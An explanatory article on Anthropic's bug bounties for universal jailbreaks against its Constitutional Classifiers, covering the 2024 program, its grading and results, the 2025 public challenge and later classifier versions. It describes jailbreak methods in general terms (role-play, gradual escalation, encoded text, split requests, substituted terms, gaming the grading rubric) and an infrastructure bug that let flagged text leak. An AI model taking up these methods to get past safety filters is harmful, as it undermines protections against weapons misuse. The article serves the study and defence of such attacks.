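# Anthropic's 2024 Bug Bounty for Universal Jailbreaks

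## What did Anthropic announce in August 2024, and why pay for universal jailbreaks?

On 8 August 2024, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would pay outsiders up to $15,000 for a general method of defeating a safety system it had not yet released. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. It ran the program with HackerOne, a company that handles reports and payments between organisations and the security researchers who find flaws in their products. The safety system was the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters on what goes into a model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published the following January, reported that no participant's report contained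 answers to all the test questions.

### Jailbreaks, red teams and bounties

Developers train models such as Claude to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets the model to answer anyway. Some jailbreaks present the request as part of a role-play, while others encode it or build up to it gradually over a long conversation.

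Red teamers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws to the organisation that can fix them. Bounties are common in software security. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* explained that they turn up bugs a company has missed and give hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Anthropic's program combined the two practices by offering red teamers money for successful attacks.

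A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer out of a model may work only for that question, or fail on the next attempt. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it for question after question. Sharma and colleagues write that such jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". As an example of what Anthropic would not pay for, Axios described a model giving out credit card information once, in a way that nobody can repeat.

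### The terms of the offer

Anthropic already had an invite-only bug bounty, run through HackerOne, that rewarded researchers for finding safety problems in publicly available models. The August initiative extended the program to an unreleased system. Participants would get early access and try to get around the new safeguards in a controlled setting.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in high-risk domains. It named two of these domains, cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the knowledge needed to make them). A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". Anthropic did not publish the number or the questions, but it promised participants detailed instructions and feedback.

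That test is narrower than the wording in the rest of the announcement, which describes a universal jailbreak as working "across a wide range of topics". That phrase suggests a method that works on both weapons and hacking questions. The definition that Sharma and colleagues adopted in 2025 requires success in only one domain, and the questions participants eventually received were all about CBRN. A null result from the program therefore applies to CBRN and is little evidence about cybersecurity, although Anthropic had named both in the announcement.

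Anthropic invited applications from experienced AI security researchers and anyone with a record of jailbreaking language models. Applications were due by 16 August, eight days after the announcement, and Anthropic said it would contact selected applicants in the fall. It planned to start small so it could refine its procedures, then open the initiative more broadly, which it did in 2025.

### Why universality

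The announcement has little argument in it beyond the remark that universal jailbreaks could have far-reaching consequences. Sharma and colleagues supplied the reasoning. They worry mainly about uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, compared with what they could do without it, and above all about uplift to people who lack scientific training. For such a person to gain much, they argue, the model's help has to meet three conditions:

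- It must be reliable, because a non-expert usually cannot check a scientific claim and has to take the answer on trust.
- It must cover the vast majority of the distinct questions on which the person needs guidance, since a complex technical process has many steps.
- It must be detailed, correct and specific. General knowledge is not enough to carry out a procedure.

A single lucky answer doesn't meet the coverage condition and usually doesn't meet the reliability condition. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, though partly because Sharma and colleagues included them in its definition. The substantive claim is that non-experts make little progress unless all three are met.

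A simple model in an appendix to the paper shows why coverage might matter. It assumes a process whose steps are independent and must all succeed. Sharma and colleagues assume a 95% chance of success at a step where the AI model answers as fully as it would with no safeguards, 50% where it gives half that detail, and 5% otherwise. With full answers to all ten questions in a ten-step process, the chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the jailbreak fails on one question, the chance drops to 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 3%. If it fails on two, the chance is below 0.2%.

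Those percentages are assumptions. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and concede that a non-expert could probably recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. Real steps also depend on each other, and some missing steps will be in a textbook. The arithmetic supports the claim that gaps lower the chance of success, especially in longer processes, but not any particular size of effect.

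The argument has other weaknesses. An attacker could use a handful of narrow jailbreaks that together cover all the steps instead of a universal one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can combine jailbreaks in practice, so they also scored each participant's reports jointly. However, finding several jailbreaks takes more work than finding one, and the person who needs the most help with the science may not be good at jailbreaking. The argument also barely covers experts, such as a trained chemist who is stuck at a single step and could gain a good deal from one answer.

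Universal jailbreaks are worth focusing on because they spread easily. One skilled person can find one and post it, and then anyone can paste it in. Anthropic made a related point when it amended its safety policy in May 2025. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main CBRN scenarios involve many users with access to unguarded models, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than model theft to lead to that.

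Anthropic also had a practical reason to pay only for universal jailbreaks. Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, told Axios of "a broad recognition that all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent". In *Anthropic will Pay You Up To $15,000 to Jailbreak its Next-Gen AI*, McKay quotes Sellitto calling the attack surface "somewhat unlimited", since a user can type anything and the model can produce nearly anything. A company that paid for every bad answer would mostly be paying to learn what it already knew. By requiring universality, Anthropic limited its spending and paid for something it did not yet know about its new system.

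### Public commitments

Anthropic described the initiative as in line with two sets of commitments it had made with other AI companies. In July 2023, several developers agreed to the earlier set, the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks. They also promised to reward people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", through bounties, contests or prizes, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties.

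The other set is the G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its first action is to identify and reduce risks throughout development, including through independent external testing, and it lists CBRN risks first. Its second action is to address weaknesses found after deployment, and the G7 encourages bounties as part of this. Anthropic's bounty was for a system it had not deployed, so it fits the call for testing better than the passage about bounties.

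Neither document obliged Anthropic to pay for jailbreaks. The White House text let companies add AI products to an ordinary security bounty, and Google did roughly that when it extended its bounty to generative AI. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) linked that step to the same White House commitments, but Google's rules excluded jailbreaks. The commitments therefore help explain why Anthropic had a bounty, but not why it chose to pay for jailbreaks.

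### The Responsible Scaling Policy and ASL-3

Anthropic's safety policy explains the target much better, although the August announcement does not mention it. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

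Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3, the next level, required stronger protection against CBRN misuse and theft of the model. In the post that introduced the policy, Anthropic said it would not deploy an ASL-3 model if world-class red teamers could show a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It stressed that this went further than a promise to carry out red teaming.

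Under such a rule, Anthropic could not release or sell more capable models without a robust defence against jailbreaks. It also needed good attackers to find out whether a defence would pass, and the bounty was a way to recruit hundreds of them. No Anthropic model required ASL-3 protection in August 2024, so the company was building and testing the defence early. It first activated ASL-3 protection in May 2025.

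Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) in October 2024, after it announced the program and before the program ended. The revision replaced the list of specific ASL-3 measures with a description of the results they had to achieve, but general-access systems still had to pass intensive red teaming. The policy's central promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

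Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had developed its input and output classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard, which it described as mainly about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. This is the company's own account, written to defend the policy's record, but it agrees with the footnote from a year earlier. The description also matches the non-expert in the argument for universality. Anthropic has since loosened the policy's structure and no longer fixes lists of safeguards in advance for future levels of capability, though the July 2026 version still commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which now include bug bounties.

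### Bounties before August 2024

Anthropic's private HackerOne program already paid for safety issues in released models, and Axios described the new initiative as an expansion of that program. Axios also wrote that no tech company had a formalized process to pay independent researchers "who discover safety flaws in their chatbot outputs". Taken literally, this was wrong, since Anthropic already had one, but it is more defensible as a claim about programs open to anyone.

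Google is the harder case because it already had a formal process for paying outsiders for AI flaws, including some that showed in outputs, but it didn't pay for the kind of safety flaw that Axios seems to have had in mind. In October 2023, Google (2023) published reward criteria for flaws in its AI products. A researcher could earn money by getting a model to reproduce sensitive, non-public items from its training data, or by planting instructions that a model would then follow to the harm of another user (a prompt injection). Google excluded using a product to generate forbidden or false content "in your own session", with jailbreaks as the named example, and getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online. It directed those complaints to a separate reporting channel.

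Sellitto was more careful, telling Axios that developers' bounties had not focused on jailbreaks in the past and that many specifically excluded them. Google's and OpenAI's criteria support this. In April 2023, OpenAI opened a bounty with Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, offering $200 to $20,000 for security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). SC Media reported that the detailed rules made problems with the content of prompts and responses, including jailbreaks, "strictly out of scope".

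OpenAI's reason, which TechTarget quoted from the Bugcrowd page, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. This is a serious objection to paying for jailbreaks. An engineer can repair the code that contains a conventional bug and close the report, but there is no particular piece of code to repair when a model is willing to answer a cleverly worded question.

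Anthropic's design partly answers this objection. The target was a layer of filters around the model, and Sharma and colleagues report that they could adapt the filters quickly when they noticed a weakness, without collecting new data by hand. A universal jailbreak is also more like a discrete bug than an isolated bad answer is, because it is a single method that a tester can reproduce and a developer can train against. OpenAI's general *Safety Bug Bounty* program still excludes jailbreaks, but in 2025 its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions.

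## How was the program run, and what did it find?

The program ran for about two months. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, to answer ten questions about CBRN.

### The prototype

Sharma and colleagues first tried training the model itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but the training did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They then turned to classifiers, separate models that label text as harmful or harmless. At first they used an existing model with written instructions as the filter. Later they trained dedicated classifiers, which let them correct weaknesses more systematically.

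The method has four steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and to let through. In a published example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The prototype had its own list, covering CBRN.
2. A helpful-only model, which has no training to refuse, writes questions in each category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
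3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, planning a whole conversation before filling in the turns. These invented attacks, together with a similar number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, generally make up less than 2% of the training data.
4. Two classifiers learn from the examples. In the prototype, both started out as copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were to guard.

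The input classifier checks what the user sends and blocks both harmful requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier checks only the answer, so an answer in code could get past it.

The output classifier runs while the model is writing. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read the text as the model writes it, without waiting for a check of the whole answer.

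To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave each example answer a single label, *y*, equal to 1 if the whole answer was harmful and 0 if not. The classifier had to predict *y* from every partial version of the answer, and training penalised it for the error at each position. In use, one high score is enough to end an answer, so the score that matters at any point is the highest so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then provides a learning signal. They therefore blended the two, using

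p = (1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far),

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Claude's refusal training stayed in place, so an attacker had to get past three layers. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice may not line up with a hole in the next.

### The participants

Around 800 people applied, mostly through the August announcement. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, scored their written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers and six people it had found by other routes, 405 in all. Most said they had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bugs full-time. The group also included university professors and newcomers.

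Sharma and colleagues count 183 of the 405 people invited as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. More than half did not meet this low threshold.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the total hours participants spent, because nobody had timed them. They divided the usage logs into equal time intervals, counted every interval in which a person sent at least one query, and chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the low end of that range. They warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the total. If the active participants did nearly all the work, they averaged about 26 hours each.

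### Grading and payment

A universal jailbreak has to produce detailed answers, so Sharma and colleagues used rubrics to measure detail. For each question, they took five answers from a helpful-only model, had a language model list the key phrases in each by topic, and merged the lists into one rubric. A participant's answer earned a point for every topic on which it contained an expected phrase, and it passed if it scored at least half the average of the helpful-only answers.

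Half of that score is less than half of the rubric, because a helpful-only answer typically covers only about two thirds of the rubric's topics. In one published example, the rubric had 12 topics, a helpful-only answer scored 10, and the pass mark was 5.

Participants submitted their answers with message IDs and decoded any text their attack had disguised. HackerOne's reviewers used Claude to grade the answers. If at least two passed, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges and graded them again. For most of the program, participants then learned which answers had passed, but not the scores, and could resubmit once. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered.

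Sharma and colleagues call this test conservative because a real non-expert would have nobody to tell them which answers are good. Participants also received a description of the system's architecture. But a real attacker has no deadline and can try as often as they like.

### Results

Participants submitted 113 reports, and reviewers marked 17 of them as not applicable. Sharma and colleagues dropped nine more that attacked the wrong domain and two that participants had resubmitted, leaving 85 to analyse.

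No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers, though nine contained answers to at least seven. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report contained more than five. The most successful participant reached six, even with all of their reports combined.

Anthropic still paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 to people who answered the survey. It paid for partial successes, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants extracted some harmful information.

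Whether the prototype held therefore depends on how strictly one defines a universal jailbreak. In their summary on Anthropic's website, Sharma and colleagues say they counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions. The paper's definition requires only "the vast majority". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper on a later version of the system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also use a looser measure, calling an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions at half detail. Any of the nine best reports from 2024 that got answers to at least eight questions would have met a similar standard.

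The questions also varied in difficulty. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. When a jailbreak has to get answers to every question, one very hard question can determine whether it succeeds. Sharma and colleagues instead conclude that testers should choose questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Participants tried most of the known kinds of attack, including role-play, gradual escalation over a conversation, encoded text, text inside images, and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. Some used other language models to help develop their attacks. Established universal jailbreaks that don't hide the harmful purpose of the request work on models without classifiers, but none of the successful reports relied on them.

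To see which layer was doing the work, Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the participants' queries and ran them against different versions of the system:

| System | Share of queries that got a passing answer |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same model with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

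The classifiers made a much larger difference on these queries than Claude's training to refuse, which had little effect. The result in the first row is surprisingly low for a model that refuses nothing. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so even that model no longer answered the original questions.

### How much the result shows

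The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. This is the most serious limit on the result, because a filter can always resist more jailbreaks by refusing more of everything. Sharma and colleagues call the rate impractically high and explain that they put robustness first when they designed the classifiers and set the thresholds. The prototype was also expensive to run. The bounty is good evidence that classifiers can withstand a couple of hundred motivated people when a high refusal rate is acceptable. It is much weaker evidence about a filter that paying customers would tolerate, which Anthropic had to build and test separately.

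The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vaguer, harmless ones and received general technical information that happened to contain phrases from the rubric. Others asked for very long answers, which earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers targeted the weakest part of the system, which was the evaluation rather than the safeguards. They read high-scoring answers and judged many much less useful than a helpful-only model's.

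That judgement is plausible, and the 16% in the table supports it. But it is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and the company published only two worked examples. The bounty's grading made the problem worse because it lacked a step used in later automated tests, in which a model made a final check on whether an answer really addressed the original question. Because of the exploit, the number of questions "answered" probably overstates how much dangerous information got out. But participants spent some of the estimated 4,720 hours on beating the rubric, so less than the full total went into attacking the classifiers.

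*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, and advised against relying on such a loss when arguing that a model is safe.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that it had deployed the system incorrectly. After the output classifier flagged an answer, up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, could still reach the user. Sharma and colleagues attribute the report's success to this error, not to a weakness in the classifiers, and say it shows that the surrounding infrastructure needs to be tested too.

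It was reasonable to exclude the report from a study of classifiers. But the bounty also tested the whole system that participants faced, and it found a way to bypass that system. An attacker would not care which component had failed. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since Cunningham and colleagues write that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks and treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

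The payment rule weakens the findings on full detail. An answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of a helpful-only answer, so participants had no financial reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives. The maximums of five questions per report and six per person were therefore reached by participants who were paid to aim for only half the detail. The finding that nobody got all ten questions answered at half detail is more reliable, because participants were paid to reach that level. In later bounties, Anthropic multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer that reached 75% of the detail.

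### From answers to uplift

Sharma and colleagues also put the results into their simple uplift model, which assumes a 95% chance of success at a step after a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance after a half-detailed one. They assume that an unguarded model always gives full answers, and that the guarded model gives full answers 60% of the time and half-detailed ones 40% of the time, based on the participant who got full answers to six of the ten questions.

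The average chance of success at each step is then 0.95 without the classifiers and 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 with them. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰ (about 7.7%) without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰ (about 2 in a million) with them, which is lower by a factor of about 36,000. The paper gives a factor of about 100,000, but that is the median of simulated runs, so it need not equal a ratio of averages.

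Sharma and colleagues think their assumptions favour the attacker, because they use the best performance among more than a hundred participants, who received feedback on their answers, and accept the rubric scores at face value. But their result is very sensitive to another assumption, that a single failure ends the whole attempt.

Suppose the person may repeat each step once, using the same answer from the model. Without the classifiers, the chance of success at a step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975. With them, it becomes 0.6 × 0.9975 + 0.4 × 0.75, or about 0.90. If the person can also ask the model again and has a new chance of getting a full answer, the chance of success with the classifiers is 1 − 0.23², or about 0.95. These retry calculations are not from the paper.

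| Assumption, for 50 steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |
| One retry per step, same answer | 88% | 0.5% | about 190 times |
| One retry per step, new answer | 88% | 6.6% | about 13 times |

Allowing a single retry removes most of the apparent protection. The classifiers still help in every row, but the "multiple orders of magnitude" that Sharma and colleagues mention comes largely from assuming 50 steps with no retries.

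*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites the bounty among large red-teaming exercises whose results are hard to connect to real-world decisions. The paper proposes estimating risk from the time misuse takes. Experts first estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work with an unguarded model, and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Red teamers then measure how much extra time it takes to get each successive request past the safeguards. If someone would have a certain chance of success after 100 hours with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes another 50, they reach the same chance after 150 hours. The safeguards reduce risk to the extent that people give up before then.

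This approach counts the time each retry takes, so the modeller does not have to either forbid retries or allow them without penalty. Clymer and colleagues stress that the inputs would still be highly uncertain. Their model also requires a curve for each red teamer showing how many questions they had answered after each hour of work, but the 2024 results consist of final scores and an estimated total of hours.

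## What followed, from the public challenge to deployed safeguards?

Anthropic could not sell a model that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so after the bounty it worked on making the classifiers less restrictive and cheaper to run.

### The improved classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested the new version with 10,000 machine-written attacks, including many of the most effective known jailbreaks and others designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

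The classifiers inconvenienced users far less than the prototype had. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 86% figure is for a model without classifiers, so the drop to 4.4% is not a comparison between the new version and the prototype. Sharma and colleagues describe those two as similarly robust. The 4.4% is also an average over separate attacks, so Anthropic needed people to attack the system to find out whether the 440 or so successes were isolated or included a universal jailbreak.

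### The February 2025 challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic hosted the improved system online and invited anyone to jailbreak it. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Claude graded the answers automatically, again by comparing them with those of an unguarded model.

Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh.

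One of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic called another entry borderline because the entrant had to adapt the method considerably for some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had advertised, so that all four winners received a prize. The most successful methods were familiar ones, such as encoded text, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous terms.

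| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improved classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Refusal cost | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 points more refusals than with no classifiers |
| Access | By invitation, 183 active participants | Open to anyone, 13,960 users |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Pass or fail after review, one resubmission | Automated grading during the attempt |
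| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | Over 10,000 hours in a week |
| Outcome | No report answered all ten | Four entrants cleared all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

Anthropic's main figures for the challenge are 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. These are smaller than the figures in the table because they leave out anyone who never passed a level, however long they tried. The table's figures are therefore a better measure of total effort. The 2024 count of active participants did not require people to have passed a level.

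Anthropic changed the filters, the questions, the participants and the grading all at once, so the two outcomes are not a simple before-and-after comparison. The difference in refusals alone could explain much of the change.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a deployed system, the company could investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers once it found a weakness.

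The point about the grader is weaker for a universal jailbreak, since an expert could check the method on questions with known answers and then share it. Retraining would help against a shared method, but only after Anthropic had noticed it.

The bounty had left open whether the filters could prevent universal jailbreaks at a refusal rate that customers might accept. In the public challenge, the filters were set to such a rate, and members of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week.

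### ASL-3 and the bounties of May 2025

For its next bounty, Anthropic returned to an invite-only program so that it could respond to submissions quickly. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers, this time guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The program again focused on CBRN. Researchers from the 2024 program took part from the start, and others could apply until it closed on 18 May.

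On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invite-only bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3 protections. It activated those protections as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 would seriously help someone trying to make a weapon, but it could no longer confidently rule that out.

Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or public forums, provided the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. It has said it is particularly concerned about biology because a virus can spread far beyond where it is released, and because advances elsewhere in biotechnology may have removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack.

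After activation, a successful attack could reveal a hole in a product that people were using, whereas in 2024 it would have shown that an unreleased system needed more work. Anthropic had planned for this in October 2024, when it described four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The bounty was to be one source of warnings for the last layer. Anthropic would then retrain the classifiers on the new attack and, if it had no immediate fix, strengthen the model's instructions in the meantime.

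### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues published the results of later red teaming in January 2026. They began with what they call the last generation of classifiers, which had separate input and output filters like the 2024 system. Testers had bypassed these classifiers by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through innocent material for the model to reassemble, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

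Such tricks can make the model's answers worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. But because the losses varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Attackers had more trouble finding disguises that worked against it, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. To save money, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Since the first classifier doesn't refuse the exchanges it flags, it can flag some harmless ones without annoying users.

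The first stage of the production version is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it calculates numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks. This adds almost no computation, since the model has already calculated the activations. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not make a whole answer look dangerous.

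About 5.5% of traffic scored high enough to go to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

In their tests, a probe and a separate classifier did better together than either did alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues counted the "high-risk" flaws in each version, meaning attacks that got at least six of the eight CBRN questions answered at half detail.

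| Version | Red-teaming queries | High-risk flaws | Attacks that answered all eight | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | None reported | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.05% | 3.5 |

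The savings are large, and the refusal rate is now a tiny fraction of the prototype's. The gain in robustness is harder to judge because the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed between three and four high-risk flaws. A system that was no better would still have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. This rough calculation is not in the paper and treats each query as an independent attempt.

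The tests also differed. For the two later versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their rubrics for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted reward money from narrow attacks to universal ones. These changes should have helped attackers and encouraged more ambitious attempts, so the low counts for the later versions are somewhat more impressive than they look.

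Participants also reported how long their attacks took to develop. The four that got answers to every question from the last generation took 27 hours on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version, and the attack that exposed its single high-risk flaw took 30 hours. These figures are closer than the 2024 results to the measurements of attackers' time that Clymer and colleagues wanted, though the development times cover only attacks that worked.

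Bounty participants also missed some universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found some in the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. They don't name the experts, though they thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for red teaming various versions. Bounty participants had sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version and, by Anthropic's account, found no attack that got fully detailed answers to every question. They sent about a third as many to the production version, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak there is weak evidence that none exists.

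### The program in 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic was running several programs through HackerOne, including bounties for weaknesses in its classifiers. It handles ordinary software flaws separately, through a program it consolidated in May 2026 under the name Anthropic Bug Bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has also returned to cybersecurity, which it left out of the 2024 questions. After redeploying its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program where security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks. Researchers do not need early access because the model is generally available. Anthropic did not announce reward amounts.

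Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. A company may scan its own code for weaknesses, while a criminal scans the same code to break in. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic has therefore accepted more mistaken refusals in cybersecurity, after spending two years reducing them for CBRN.

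With the program came a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It adds up scores on four points:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

Universality was the deciding criterion in 2024 but is now one of four. Anthropic can also raise the final rating when a single output is dangerous enough, even if the method is narrow. This partly addresses the objection that an expert may need only one answer. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero, however broad it is. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. It would have rated as serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

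Anthropic no longer expects to rely on bounty participants as its best attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its goal of building an internal red team that finds more potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined. According to Mowshowitz, the assessment also indicates that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

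### Traffic that never reached the filters

The same assessment disclosed that the biological-weapons classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). No jailbreak bounty was designed to catch this failure. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz gives the same figures.

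The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking to misuse the model could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It has revised its February 2026 rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

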